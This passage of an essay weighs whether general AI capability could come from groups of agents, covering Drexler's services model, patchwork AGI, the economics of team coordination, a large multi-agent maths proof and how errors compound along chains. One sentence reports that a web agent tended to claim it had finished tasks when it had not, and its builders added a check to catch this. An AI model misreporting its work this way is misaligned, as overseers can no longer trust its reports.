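This reply works only if the collection is complete, as Drexler acknowledged. He said that someone who expects a unified agent to offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. Ngo doubted that it was feasible, at least at a competitive price, so the reply does not address his objection.

### One expensive model and many cheap uses

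Ngo's point about shared faculties turned out to describe the next few years rather well. Companies began to train *foundation models*, large models that learn from very broad data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks at low cost. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference with invented prices. ("CAIS" stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for the complete set.) Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating n tasks then costs n trillion dollars, and companies would work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Now suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion to create and that adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The total in billions of dollars is

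999 + n

The first task still costs $1 trillion. But ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion, so once the first is worth automating, nearly all the others are too.

The post still predicts specialised systems, for a different reason. General models cost more to run, so after adapting one to a job, a company will want to shrink it as far as the job allows. A translation model can probably shrink a lot, while one that acts as a chief executive might need as much breadth as possible.

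This considerably weakens the strong claim as a forecast. Engineers might still have reached general capability by combining many single-skill systems, but nobody has much reason to try when the parts can all be cheap models derived from one broad model. Drexler has since accepted that language models weaken the argument from complexity, though not decisively. His picture holds up better as a description of how people use AI. They use it task by task, and a subagent that reads a set of instructions, returns a file and shuts down is a service in exactly his sense, although usually only its assignment is narrow.

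### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea in a form that fits language-model agents. Its hypothesis is mainly the weak claim that patchwork AGI may come first, whether or not a single general system follows.

Proponents start from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may reason at a doctoral level on a hard problem and then make a silly mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a network can send each task to an agent that is good at it, and break up tasks that no agent can handle whole. Proponents also mention that most models could only finish software tasks up to about three hours long. That figure is already out of date. This is a reason for caution about the hypothesis, which depends on single models keeping their gaps for a while.

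Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, which is in charge, asks agent B to search the web for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures and the news, and A writes up the result. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability, financial analysis, that none of its members has.

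The main thing B and D lack, though, is tools. A developer could give one model a search engine, a document parser and somewhere to run code, and it could then attempt the whole report. The group in the example does exceed its members, but largely because of how someone divided the tools among them. A more convincing example would need members whose models differ. Tomašev and colleagues do identify another source of difference, which is the harness. Developers often build a harness around the knowledge and habits of one field, which can make the agent better in that field and worse elsewhere. Two agents could therefore have different strengths even if they run on the same model.

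Their economic argument seems stronger to me than the example would suggest on its own.

Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so firms choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if frontier prices fell a lot, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. Such a market would reward people for building better ways to direct many agents, and general capability would be what Tomašev and colleagues call a "state of affairs" rather than a product. Cursor's experience is consistent with the argument about price, because giving most of the work on SQLite to a cheaper model cut the bill by almost 90%. But that model could write any part of the program, so the saving is not evidence for narrow specialists.

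Agents also have to find and understand each other. Tomašev and colleagues think common standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, may matter as much as the agents' own skills. With these standards, an agent could find another with a skill it lacks and pass it the task, or buy the skill in a market. This might not require a central manager. General capability could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduced a much better program for directing existing agents.

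How soon this happens depends partly on the cost of adoption. When firms took up electricity and computers, they first spent heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. However good the agents are, the network will stay sparse if connecting them to a firm's work stays expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if standards bring that cost close to zero.

A group of agents that also includes people could trivially do whatever people can, so Tomašev and colleagues count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating. The people may only carry out narrow jobs for the agents, such as expert or physical tasks.

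Nobody could identify such a system by testing one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and watch for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information. But it is difficult to establish what the members can do alone. If that baseline is as uncertain as Qwen's was on the long web tasks, a network could seem to outperform its members only because the members were tested badly.

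### A team of coders and writers

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), of Google DeepMind, model the benefit of complementary skills mathematically in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper on the economics of firms. The small example at the start of the paper shows what a team can gain and where the gain comes from.

Each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. A coder has 9 and 1, and a writer has 1 and 9. If a firm's average scores are a for coding and b for writing, its competence is the harmonic mean of the two:

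L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This kind of average stays close to the lower number, which suits work where weakness in one skill ruins the result. A coder working alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, even though nobody in it scores above 1.8 alone. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*.

Workers also have a coordination score, which affects how well the firm grows. With m workers and an average coordination score of c, output per worker is

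L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last is the cost of keeping more people in step, and it shrinks output as the firm grows whenever c is below 1. Output per worker is highest at a size of

m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

Coders and writers both score 0.75 for coordination, so their best team size is six. The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 in each skill but 0.97 for coordination.

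| Firm | Competence | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5.0 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| The same six and a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 91.0 |

The coordinator is the worst worker in the economy by any individual test and would produce about 2.3 alone, but she adds about 8 to the team's output. Her skill at coordinating explains most of the difference. By the same formula, a seventh member who was equally bad at coding and writing, and no better than the others at coordinating, would have added only about 2.6. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time would miss most of her value.

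Once c passes 1, output per worker no longer peaks, and every increase in size makes the firm more productive. Imas and colleagues think people stay below that threshold because attention is limited, knowledge gets lost when work changes hands, and workers have goals of their own. Copies of one AI model might escape these limits because they share the same training, can pass on their entire working record and can pursue one objective. It is unclear whether AI will cross the threshold. Imas and colleagues judge that present agents coordinate poorly, and cite Noam Brown's low estimate of what teamwork contributed at OpenAI. The hope that agents can pass on everything is also more realistic for code than for computer use, where a program can't merge two running machines.

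The makeup of the team matters a great deal for the assembly view, because the jump from 1.8 to 5 comes from combining people with different skills. The AI workers in the model are identical copies, so averaging their scores gives the same scores again. A thousand copies of an agent with 3 in both skills still have a competence of 3, though they can produce more, and vastly more above the coordination threshold. The model would allow a mosaic of different specialised AI systems. It would also allow a single agent with 6 in both skills, which would be more competent than the mixed human team.

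The size of the jump also depends partly on the formula. With an ordinary average in place of the harmonic mean, a lone coder would score (9+1)/2 = 5, the same as the team, so the mosaic would add nothing. The example therefore applies to tasks that need several skills, where being excellent at one doesn't make up for being bad at another. Many jobs are plausibly like that. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts.

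### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend assembly from history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Earlier leaps in intelligence, they argue, came from new kinds of group and not from better individual brains, so they think the idea of one enormous artificial mind is almost certainly wrong. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the social group. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate for longer than any one person's career. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding, or needing to understand, the economy that depended on them.

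The history of human institutions clearly shows that groups can outdo their members, but it is much weaker evidence for the strong claim. The scribe had a narrow job but could also talk, cook, raise children and learn another trade. Institutions combine people who are already general, so their history doesn't show whether parts without that breadth would gain it when combined.

Evans and colleagues also see group-like reasoning within single models. In related work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, researchers found that the models' written reasoning resembled a conversation in which different points of view questioned and corrected one another. Amplifying this conversational style made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers also produced more of it. Evans and colleagues take this to mean that good reasoning is social even within one mind.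 The findings could equally mean that a single model can get much of the benefit of a group by itself, which would make assembling groups of agents less necessary.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo would disagree with that conclusion. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from teams of AI agents that think in different ways than from one superintelligent agent. A model that criticises its own work draws on the same training that produced its mistakes. If it has never learned about some chemical interaction, its internal critic probably hasn't either.

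Part of their case rests on a result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Imagine solvers who each improve a solution step by step until their method finds nothing better. Let S₁ be the set of solutions at which solver 1 gets stuck, S₂ the same for solver 2, and so on. If each takes over where another stops, the team gets stuck only at solutions in

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

that is, where every member is stuck. Members with different methods get stuck in different places, so this set can be very small. If the members are identical, it is just S₁, and the team does no better than one of them. Hong and Page proved that on sufficiently hard problems a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual solvers.

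Singer and Garzino Demo add that diverse communities keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades most researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. A community can also include both cautious and reckless members, while it is hard for one researcher to be both.

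They distinguish three ways to make AI agents differ. A developer can add randomness to a single model's output, give copies of it different roles, or use models with different training data or designs. They consider the last the deepest kind of difference because such models are least likely to share mistakes. But they also expect real benefits from giving one model different roles, such as economist and political theorist. This is in some tension with their doubts about self-criticism, because a model with a gap in its knowledge of chemistry would have the same gap in both roles.

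Singer and Garzino Demo offer no experiments with AI teams. Their argument is about discovery, where many approaches fail and one success is enough. A group that is excellent at finding new theories might still be no better than its members at routine work such as filing expenses. They also call the drawbacks of running diverse AI groups manageable and often negligible, because programs don't have personal quarrels, but the seventy thousand merge conflicts at Cursor suggest that agents can still get in each other's way.

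### Getting there first

Ngo rejected much of Drexler's case but was sympathetic to something close to the weak claim. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he wrote that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system superhuman at nearly everything. For instance, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

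Read literally, the weak claim is almost too easy to satisfy. A group that includes the best available model can do whatever that model can do, by giving it the whole task and leaving the other agents idle. So, apart from the time it takes to organise the group, it can never reach general capability later than the best single model. The claim's importance therefore depends on how much earlier a group could get there. A few weeks would hardly matter, but if the lead were several years, people who watched only single models would be misjudging when general capability would arrive.

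A network's lead over single models depends on how quickly developers fill the gaps in those models, and on whether different models have different gaps. If one model is bad at reading charts and another is good at it, a network of the two can have the skill before the weaker model's developers fix the problem. If every available model has the same gap, adding more of them helps only if the way they are connected supplies what is missing. For example, a model that keeps no memory between sessions can leave notes for the next one to read. Sceptics and supporters of assembly disagree about how much of what current models lack can be made up in this way.

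## The case that assembly is not enough

Most sceptics accept that groups of agents get results, but doubt that the grouping explains those results or that more of it would lead to general capability. Some credit the model inside the agents, and some expect better models to make today's arrangements obsolete. Others think that much mental work can't be divided among agents, or that people have an ability no number of agents would supply. A person can hold any one of these views without accepting the others.

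### Ten thousand copies of one mathematician

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This question was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down this way, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

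OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. They also got some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

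Because of that success, the staff decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new result to start from. They switched mid-run to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the start. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

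Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes Noam Brown, who gives most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

In *Noam Brown*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Brown about the run, and Brown described a team of agents as a way of using *test-time compute*, the computing power a finished model uses while working on a task. Reasoning models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI spreads the thinking over many agents. This is less efficient than one long train of thought, because no agent has everything the others have found.

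Extra thinking also helps little unless the model is already fairly capable. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that reasoning methods would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, much as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. The same presumably applies to teams of agents, so ten thousand copies of GPT-2 working together would not have proved anything about fluids.

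Every agent in the run used the same general model, so the run provides almost no evidence about combining systems with narrow skills. Whether the right figure is 10% or 50% therefore matters little to the strong claim about assembly.

The figure matters more for the weak claim, that groups will reach general capability before single models do, and there is a good reply to Brown. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a hundred years of agent time. A lone agent would have needed less, since the groups must have duplicated some work and followed many dead ends, but even a tenth of that time is a decade. The proof required the model, and having it in September also required the team, so splitting the credit between them by percentage doesn't mean much. Brown's split also leaves out the staff, who noticed which problem the agents were making progress on and sent them to work on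 it.

A rough comparison supports Brown. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had just solved three closely related problems with the help of a language model, and Buckmaster said this kind of work now takes a mathematician working with a model one month. Understanding AI describes their approach as broadly the same as that of OpenAI's agents. So two experts and a good model solved these problems without thousands of agents, although the problems were somewhat simpler and the two brought a great deal of expertise.

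### Structure that better models outgrow

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods able to use ever more computing power eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that rely on what people know about the problem. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, for instance, relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of positions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained the pattern by the falling price of computation. With fixed computing power, a researcher can get better results only by building in human knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and the knowledge that helped at first can get in the way.

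A manager's instructions, a list of roles and a rule about which agent may edit which file encode human knowledge about how to organise work. If Sutton is right, they help current models but will eventually hold back better ones.

Brown applied the lesson to agents in the Latent Space interview, where he called harnesses a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". He objected to software that does the model's reasoning for it, but was happy for a game-playing model to have a tool that checks whether a move is legal. Before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Then OpenAI trained models that could reason from the question alone, and these systems often made them perform worse. Brown admitted that harnesses help products today, but advised developers not to spend six months building one that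 the next model might make useless.

Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Hong Kong tested this fairly directly in *Webwright*. Their web agent runs in a single loop, with no manager or subagents, and its harness has about a thousand lines of code. The model uses a terminal to write a short program that opens a browser, fills in a whole form and takes screenshots at points the model chooses, rather than clicking through the page one step at a time. If something goes wrong, it reads the error, corrects the program and runs it again in a fresh browser. The code and logs persist between steps, so the agent can discard a browser session without losing its work.

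With GPT-5.4, this agent completed 86.7% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the best result among openly published harnesses under that test's automatic grading. It scored 60.1% on the long tasks in Odysseys, compared with the best published result in April 2026 of 44.5%, by Opus 4.6 working from screenshots. Zhang and colleagues have since measured 67.0% for their spine-and-branch team, but they used different models and perhaps more lenient grading, so the two scores don't show which design is better.

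These scores support Brown's view that complicated structure is often unnecessary, but the harness still matters. Changing how GPT-5.4 could act raised its score on Odysseys by almost 27 points, from 33.5% in a conventional harness. The new harness is also less bare than it sounds, because even with a good model, somebody had to design the checking and the memory. The agent tended to report that it had finished when it hadn't, so Lu and colleagues made it rerun its final program in an empty folder and judge the outcome before it could stop. Its history also outgrew the context window, so the harness summarizes the history every 20 steps.

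### Teamwork as a trained skill

Sutton's lesson counts against fixed roles but not against using many agents, which is a way of turning computing power into results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) made this reply a year before the Navier–Stokes run. Its example was Claude Research, a product in which a lead agent sends others to look things up. On Anthropic's internal test, the group did 90.2% better than a single agent while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Anthropic had written the roles by hand, including one just for citations, and had specified in the lead agent's instructions how many helpers it should start.

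Epoch AI expected such rules to disappear, as "let's think step by step" did. People had to add that phrase to their requests to get careful answers until training made them the default. By the same logic, a model that practises with copies of itself can learn when to start helpers, how to divide a task and what to do when two helpers interfere with each other. The agent that has seen the task is also better placed to make these choices than an engineer who wrote the rules months earlier. Epoch AI said it wouldn't be surprised to see major announcements of models trained to coordinate within a year or two.

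At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI was still presenting groups of agents as strict hierarchies, according to Understanding AI, but its newer agents create their own structure to suit the task. People outside the large companies can also train agents to communicate. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a guide to doing so, with an example that runs in about five hours and costs roughly $50. It warns that letting agents exchange messages does not by itself improve their performance.

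Brown had been working towards this all along. In the 2025 interview he complained that most research on groups of agents ignored the bitter lesson, and compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen. Stone Age people had the same bodies as people today but built no reactors or computer chips. He attributed the difference to thousands of years of cooperation and competition among very many people, and thought billions of AIs could build up something similar.

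Brown was more cautious about how the agents would learn. The program AlphaZero became far better than any human at Go by playing against itself, and many people hope that language models could improve the same way. But self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in games like Go, where there are two players and one wins exactly what the other loses. It has no such guarantee elsewhere, and Brown expected that simply applying it to mathematics would produce strange behaviour. Agents that learn to cooperate still need somebody to choose their goal well.

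If coordination becomes a trained skill, improving models and improving teams partly become the same task, because the skill belongs to the model. This would support the view that groups of agents will be powerful, but weaken the case that general capability will come from a market of separate specialists, since the best team may consist of copies of the best model.

### Work that doesn't divide

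Epoch AI acknowledged that groups of agents gain a lot only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. It called the proportion of such tasks an open problem, but thought most economically relevant work would qualify, partly because agents can share some context as they go. The limited evidence from computer use is less encouraging, since only about 18% of Zhang and colleagues' long desktop tasks had parts worth splitting off.

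The *factored cognition* hypothesis is the most ambitious version of the idea that mental work can be divided. It holds that people or programs can solve complex mental tasks by breaking them into subtasks, and breaking those up in turn, until each piece is easy. The pieces have to be self-contained, so that somebody can solve one without knowing the larger task. This is a much stronger requirement than in ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows the team's goal. The researchers who studied the hypothesis were mainly interested in safety, and hoped to build a very capable system out of small steps by a helper they could trust, such as a person or a program that imitates one.

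Ought, a non-profit that researches AI alignment, tried something close to this with people in autumn 2018. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who published the results in 2020, had volunteers solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. One puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as the sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had never seen the problem. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

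The 103 volunteers put in 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved only four. On one puzzle, 41 people worked in succession, but a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because their ten-minute turns were too short to understand the program and find the error. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts, with no hint of what to try next. The turns that went well began with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest.

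Goldhaber and Evans did not regard this as a refutation. The players had little practice, 15 of the puzzles never got more than five players, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. But the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that anyone who had worked in a company should have expected the result. Companies could make a lot of money by dividing mental work cleanly, yet they still do it poorly. Wentworth argued that clean ways to divide a problem are rare and hard to find.

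Wentworth's example is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Although together they have all the necessary knowledge, an owner who was also trained in law would usually write a better contract. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described the same thing in technical projects, where the best answer to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, but only someone who understands both would notice.

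Wentworth offered all this as a deliberately one-sided statement of intuition and allowed for large exceptions, such as production lines and markets in interchangeable goods. The disputed question is whether a group can succeed when each member does only a small part.

Critics of the argument replied that companies are a poor model for groups of AI agents. Imas and colleagues noted that much economic theory attributes the inefficiency of organisations to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one model might not have. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people already have plenty of coordination problems, even though their members mostly want the same thing. Members don't know what others know or how much a request will burden them, and sharing a goal doesn't give them that information.

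Agents also read much faster than the relay players, taking seconds to read ten pages. That removes the most obvious cause of the relay's failure, but not every cause. The grouped agents that Shen and colleagues studied could read quickly too, and they still kept repeating things that others had already tried. The better reply to Wentworth may be that a group can help without dividing a problem neatly. OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes groups gained from trying different approaches and pooling what they learned. Each agent could know what the problem was, which the factored cognition hypothesis does not allow.

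Wentworth's argument therefore weakens the case for Drexler's narrow services more than the case for a team of general agents. If problems rarely divide cleanly, the parts have to be large, and a part that covers both the law and the owner's wishes is no longer very narrow.

### Calculators and concepts

Some critics think that even a collection of systems that could do everything would lack intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes this view and then attacks it. The view comes from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who say that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance. A physicist who understands the law for gravity can apply it, with small changes, to electric charge and sound. A system that learns each of these separately does "more with more". Krakauer and colleagues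 think language models are closer to such a system, and call them "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". They also cite experiments in which people reorganised how they represented a task within minutes of hearing an instruction, while other primates needed laborious trial and error to do the same.

Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that by this standard most human thinking wouldn't count as intelligent. In a well-known study from 1980, people read about a general who split up an army and attacked a fortress along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found the answer. In another, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and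 all of them found it.

Experts do not transfer their skills well either. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowd. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge store of familiar patterns, which looks flexible because the expert has met so many cases. Even scientific breakthroughs seem to come largely from making many attempts and keeping the few that work. Kilov argues that if human intelligence works this way, then an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them, would be general intelligence too.

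The experiment with the general unexpectedly helps the assembly view, because people already had the idea they needed and a one-sentence hint from someone else was enough to make them use it. A manager can give a subagent that kind of hint, as MACU's manager did when it sent one the alternative spellings of a hotel's name.

But Kilov's evidence concerns the skills that experts already have. The neurologist who is bad at diagnosing hearts could retrain as a cardiologist, and the accountants presumably learned the new law in the end. People keep learning new skills, usually without an engineer's help, while a collection of specialist agents has only the skills that somebody has built into it. So Kilov gives good reason to accept that a complete collection of specialists would count as general, but little reason to think that a collection could become complete, or stay complete when the tax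 law changes. If general capability is defined only by what a system can do, Krakauer and colleagues lose the argument about the word "general", but their practical point still holds that a system without broad concepts may need a new part for every new kind of problem.

### When skills collide

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tests whether a language model can combine narrow skills that it has learned separately. Almost none of the work on agents uses parts that are really narrow in skill. Here, each skill is a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 learned vectors that goes before the input and works like an instruction, but isn't in any human language. The model itself never changes. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

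Suppose the model carries out skill A correctly with probability P_A and skill B with probability P_B. If the two didn't disturb each other, then putting both blocks in front of the same input should give the right final answer with a probability of about

P_A × P_B

Two skills that each work 95% of the time would succeed together about 90% of the time. But none of the seven models in the study averaged above 7.6% accuracy when combining the two skills. When one call applied the first skill and a program passed its written answer to another call that applied the second, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

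The researchers found several obstacles but no single cause. A gap of 20 empty positions between a skill and its input stopped 63 of 66 skills from working reliably. Training a skill next to its future partners raised accuracy to 98.0% on one model, but accuracy fell to 12.7% when a different block that performed the same operation replaced a partner. The replacement worked at least 90% of the time by itself. The skill had apparently adapted to its particular partner rather than to the operation that partner performed.

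Sceptics can conclude from this that being good at the parts doesn't make a system good at the whole, and that two specialists with the same job description may not be interchangeable. But the comparison between one call and two favours chaining. Skills that badly disrupted each other inside a single pass of the model worked almost perfectly as a chain, because the second skill received a clean written result. The experimenters did make the chain's job easy by choosing the skills and their order, which Ngo thought would need a general manager, and the digits contained everything the second skill needed. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and they weren't acting as agents. The result shows that narrow skills can combine through text when the task divides cleanly and somebody has already found where to divide it.

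### Learning on the job

An office assistant with a year's experience is much more useful than an equally clever one who started on Monday, because she has learned which supplier is always late and how her manager likes reports. A model's training usually ends before it starts work, so it doesn't retain what happened on the job a month ago unless a harness feeds that information back in. Adding more agents that don't learn from their work doesn't solve this, because each one has the same problem.

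Models' slow learning makes the problem worse. In the Latent Space interview, a host suggested that a person might learn from five examples what takes a machine two hundred. Brown thought an exact comparison was difficult but agreed that models need more data than people do, and called this probably one of the most important unsolved questions in the field. It matters little for facts that are all over the internet, but it matters more for something like a small firm's way of handling complaints, which may appear in only a few dozen emails.

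Supporters of assembly answer that agents can write down what they work out. Webwright's agent produces a program each time it completes a task, and Lu and colleagues turn these programs into tools that other agents can use. A model as small as Qwen3.5-9B could then complete tasks by choosing the right tool, on websites where a stronger model had already worked out what to do. As the library grows, the agents that use it get better at their work even though no model has changed. Lu and colleagues describe this as a form of continuous learning, but they acknowledge that the library needs upkeep. Websites change and scripts can fail without an error message, so old scripts have to be tested and retired when they no longer work. Very small scripts are reliable but not very useful, while large ones fit only the task they came from.

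How much expertise written records can hold depends on what expertise consists of. A script or a note can hold a procedure, or the fact that a supplier is late. But if Kilov is right that experts rely on thousands of patterns that they practised until recognition became quick, much of what they know would be hard to write down. Somebody would have to train it into a model. This is possible. Brown recommended that a company use its own data to specialise a model by reinforcement learning, and Drexler's services for building services would do the same automatically. But each new skill would need enough examples to learn from, which raises the unsolved question about data again. An assembly that could train new members from a few dozen emails would have most of what the sceptics say is missing, and so would a single model that could learn from as little.

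### No shared timetable

Doubts about assembly don't imply a particular timeline for general capability. Brown expects better models to keep replacing the structures that people build around them. One of his measures of progress is how soon AI will be able to do what takes a person a year. In 2026, in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said that models couldn't quite do this for most things but were getting closer. In 2025, the delay that worried him most was waiting for results. If a model has to think for three weeks before anyone can judge the answer, each round of research takes at least three weeks, and a drug that may extend human life takes far longer to test.

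The futurist Ramez Naam also thinks that extra agents mostly add speed, but he draws a different conclusion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October 2026, he argued that AI will probably need new conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain its own improvement, and that parallel agents look much less useful for finding them than for searching among known options. On his view, even millions of copies of today's models would not reach that point soon.

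Anyone who thinks an ingredient is missing also has to guess how long it will take to find, and such guesses have often been wrong. In late 2021 Brown told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that general AI was quite far away because language models had no general way of reasoning. Sutskever agreed that they needed one, but thought it might not be so hard to find. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. Brown has since said that he was right that models needed a way to reason, but that finding one took less time than he expected.

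## Do errors build up along a chain?

A chain can have every skill that a job requires and still usually fail, because it has to get a whole series of steps right. Suppose the Lisbon errand takes 20 steps, from opening the airline's website to submitting the expense form, and the agents get each step right 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and any failure ruins the result, the errand succeeds with a probability of

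0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Agents that get each step right 99% of the time complete a 20-step errand 82% of the time, compared with 36% for agents that are right 95% of the time. A chain becomes more likely to fail than succeed after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long.

The arithmetic is the same whether one agent takes all 20 steps or 20 agents take one each, except that each hand-over can also fail. How well it describes real chains depends on whether agents can repair their mistakes and whether the steps fail independently.

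### The half-life of an agent

In practice nobody knows how many steps a task has or how hard each one is. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by measuring tasks in time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had given agents 170 tasks in programming, security, reasoning and machine learning, and had estimated how long each would take a person. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. If T is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

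S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen reliability p:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

For 80% reliability this is 0.32T, about a third of T, and for 99% it is 0.0145T, about one seventieth. An agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take about four hours and 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes.

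The half-life model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

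People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. But the human curve also mixes people of different ability, which alone could produce the same slow decline.

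### Checking and retrying

Many errors on a computer do no lasting harm. An agent that picks the wrong month in a calendar can pick again, as long as it gets feedback that the month is wrong.

Suppose a verifier inspects every step, catches 90% of failures and allows one retry. Out of 1,000 steps, 950 succeed at once. The verifier catches 45 of the 50 failures, and about 43 of those succeed the second time. The success rate for a step becomes

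0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993

and the 20-step chain now succeeds 86% of the time instead of 36%. Most of the remaining failures are ones that the verifier missed, so unlimited retries would raise the figure only to 90%. Beyond the first retry, a better verifier is worth more than extra attempts.

The example uses optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. If it wrongly rejects one correct step in ten, the agent sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and the chain's success rate falls to 79%. The example also assumes that a second attempt has the same 95% chance of success as the first, even though the agent has just failed at that step. If retries work only half the time, the chain succeeds 57% of the time.
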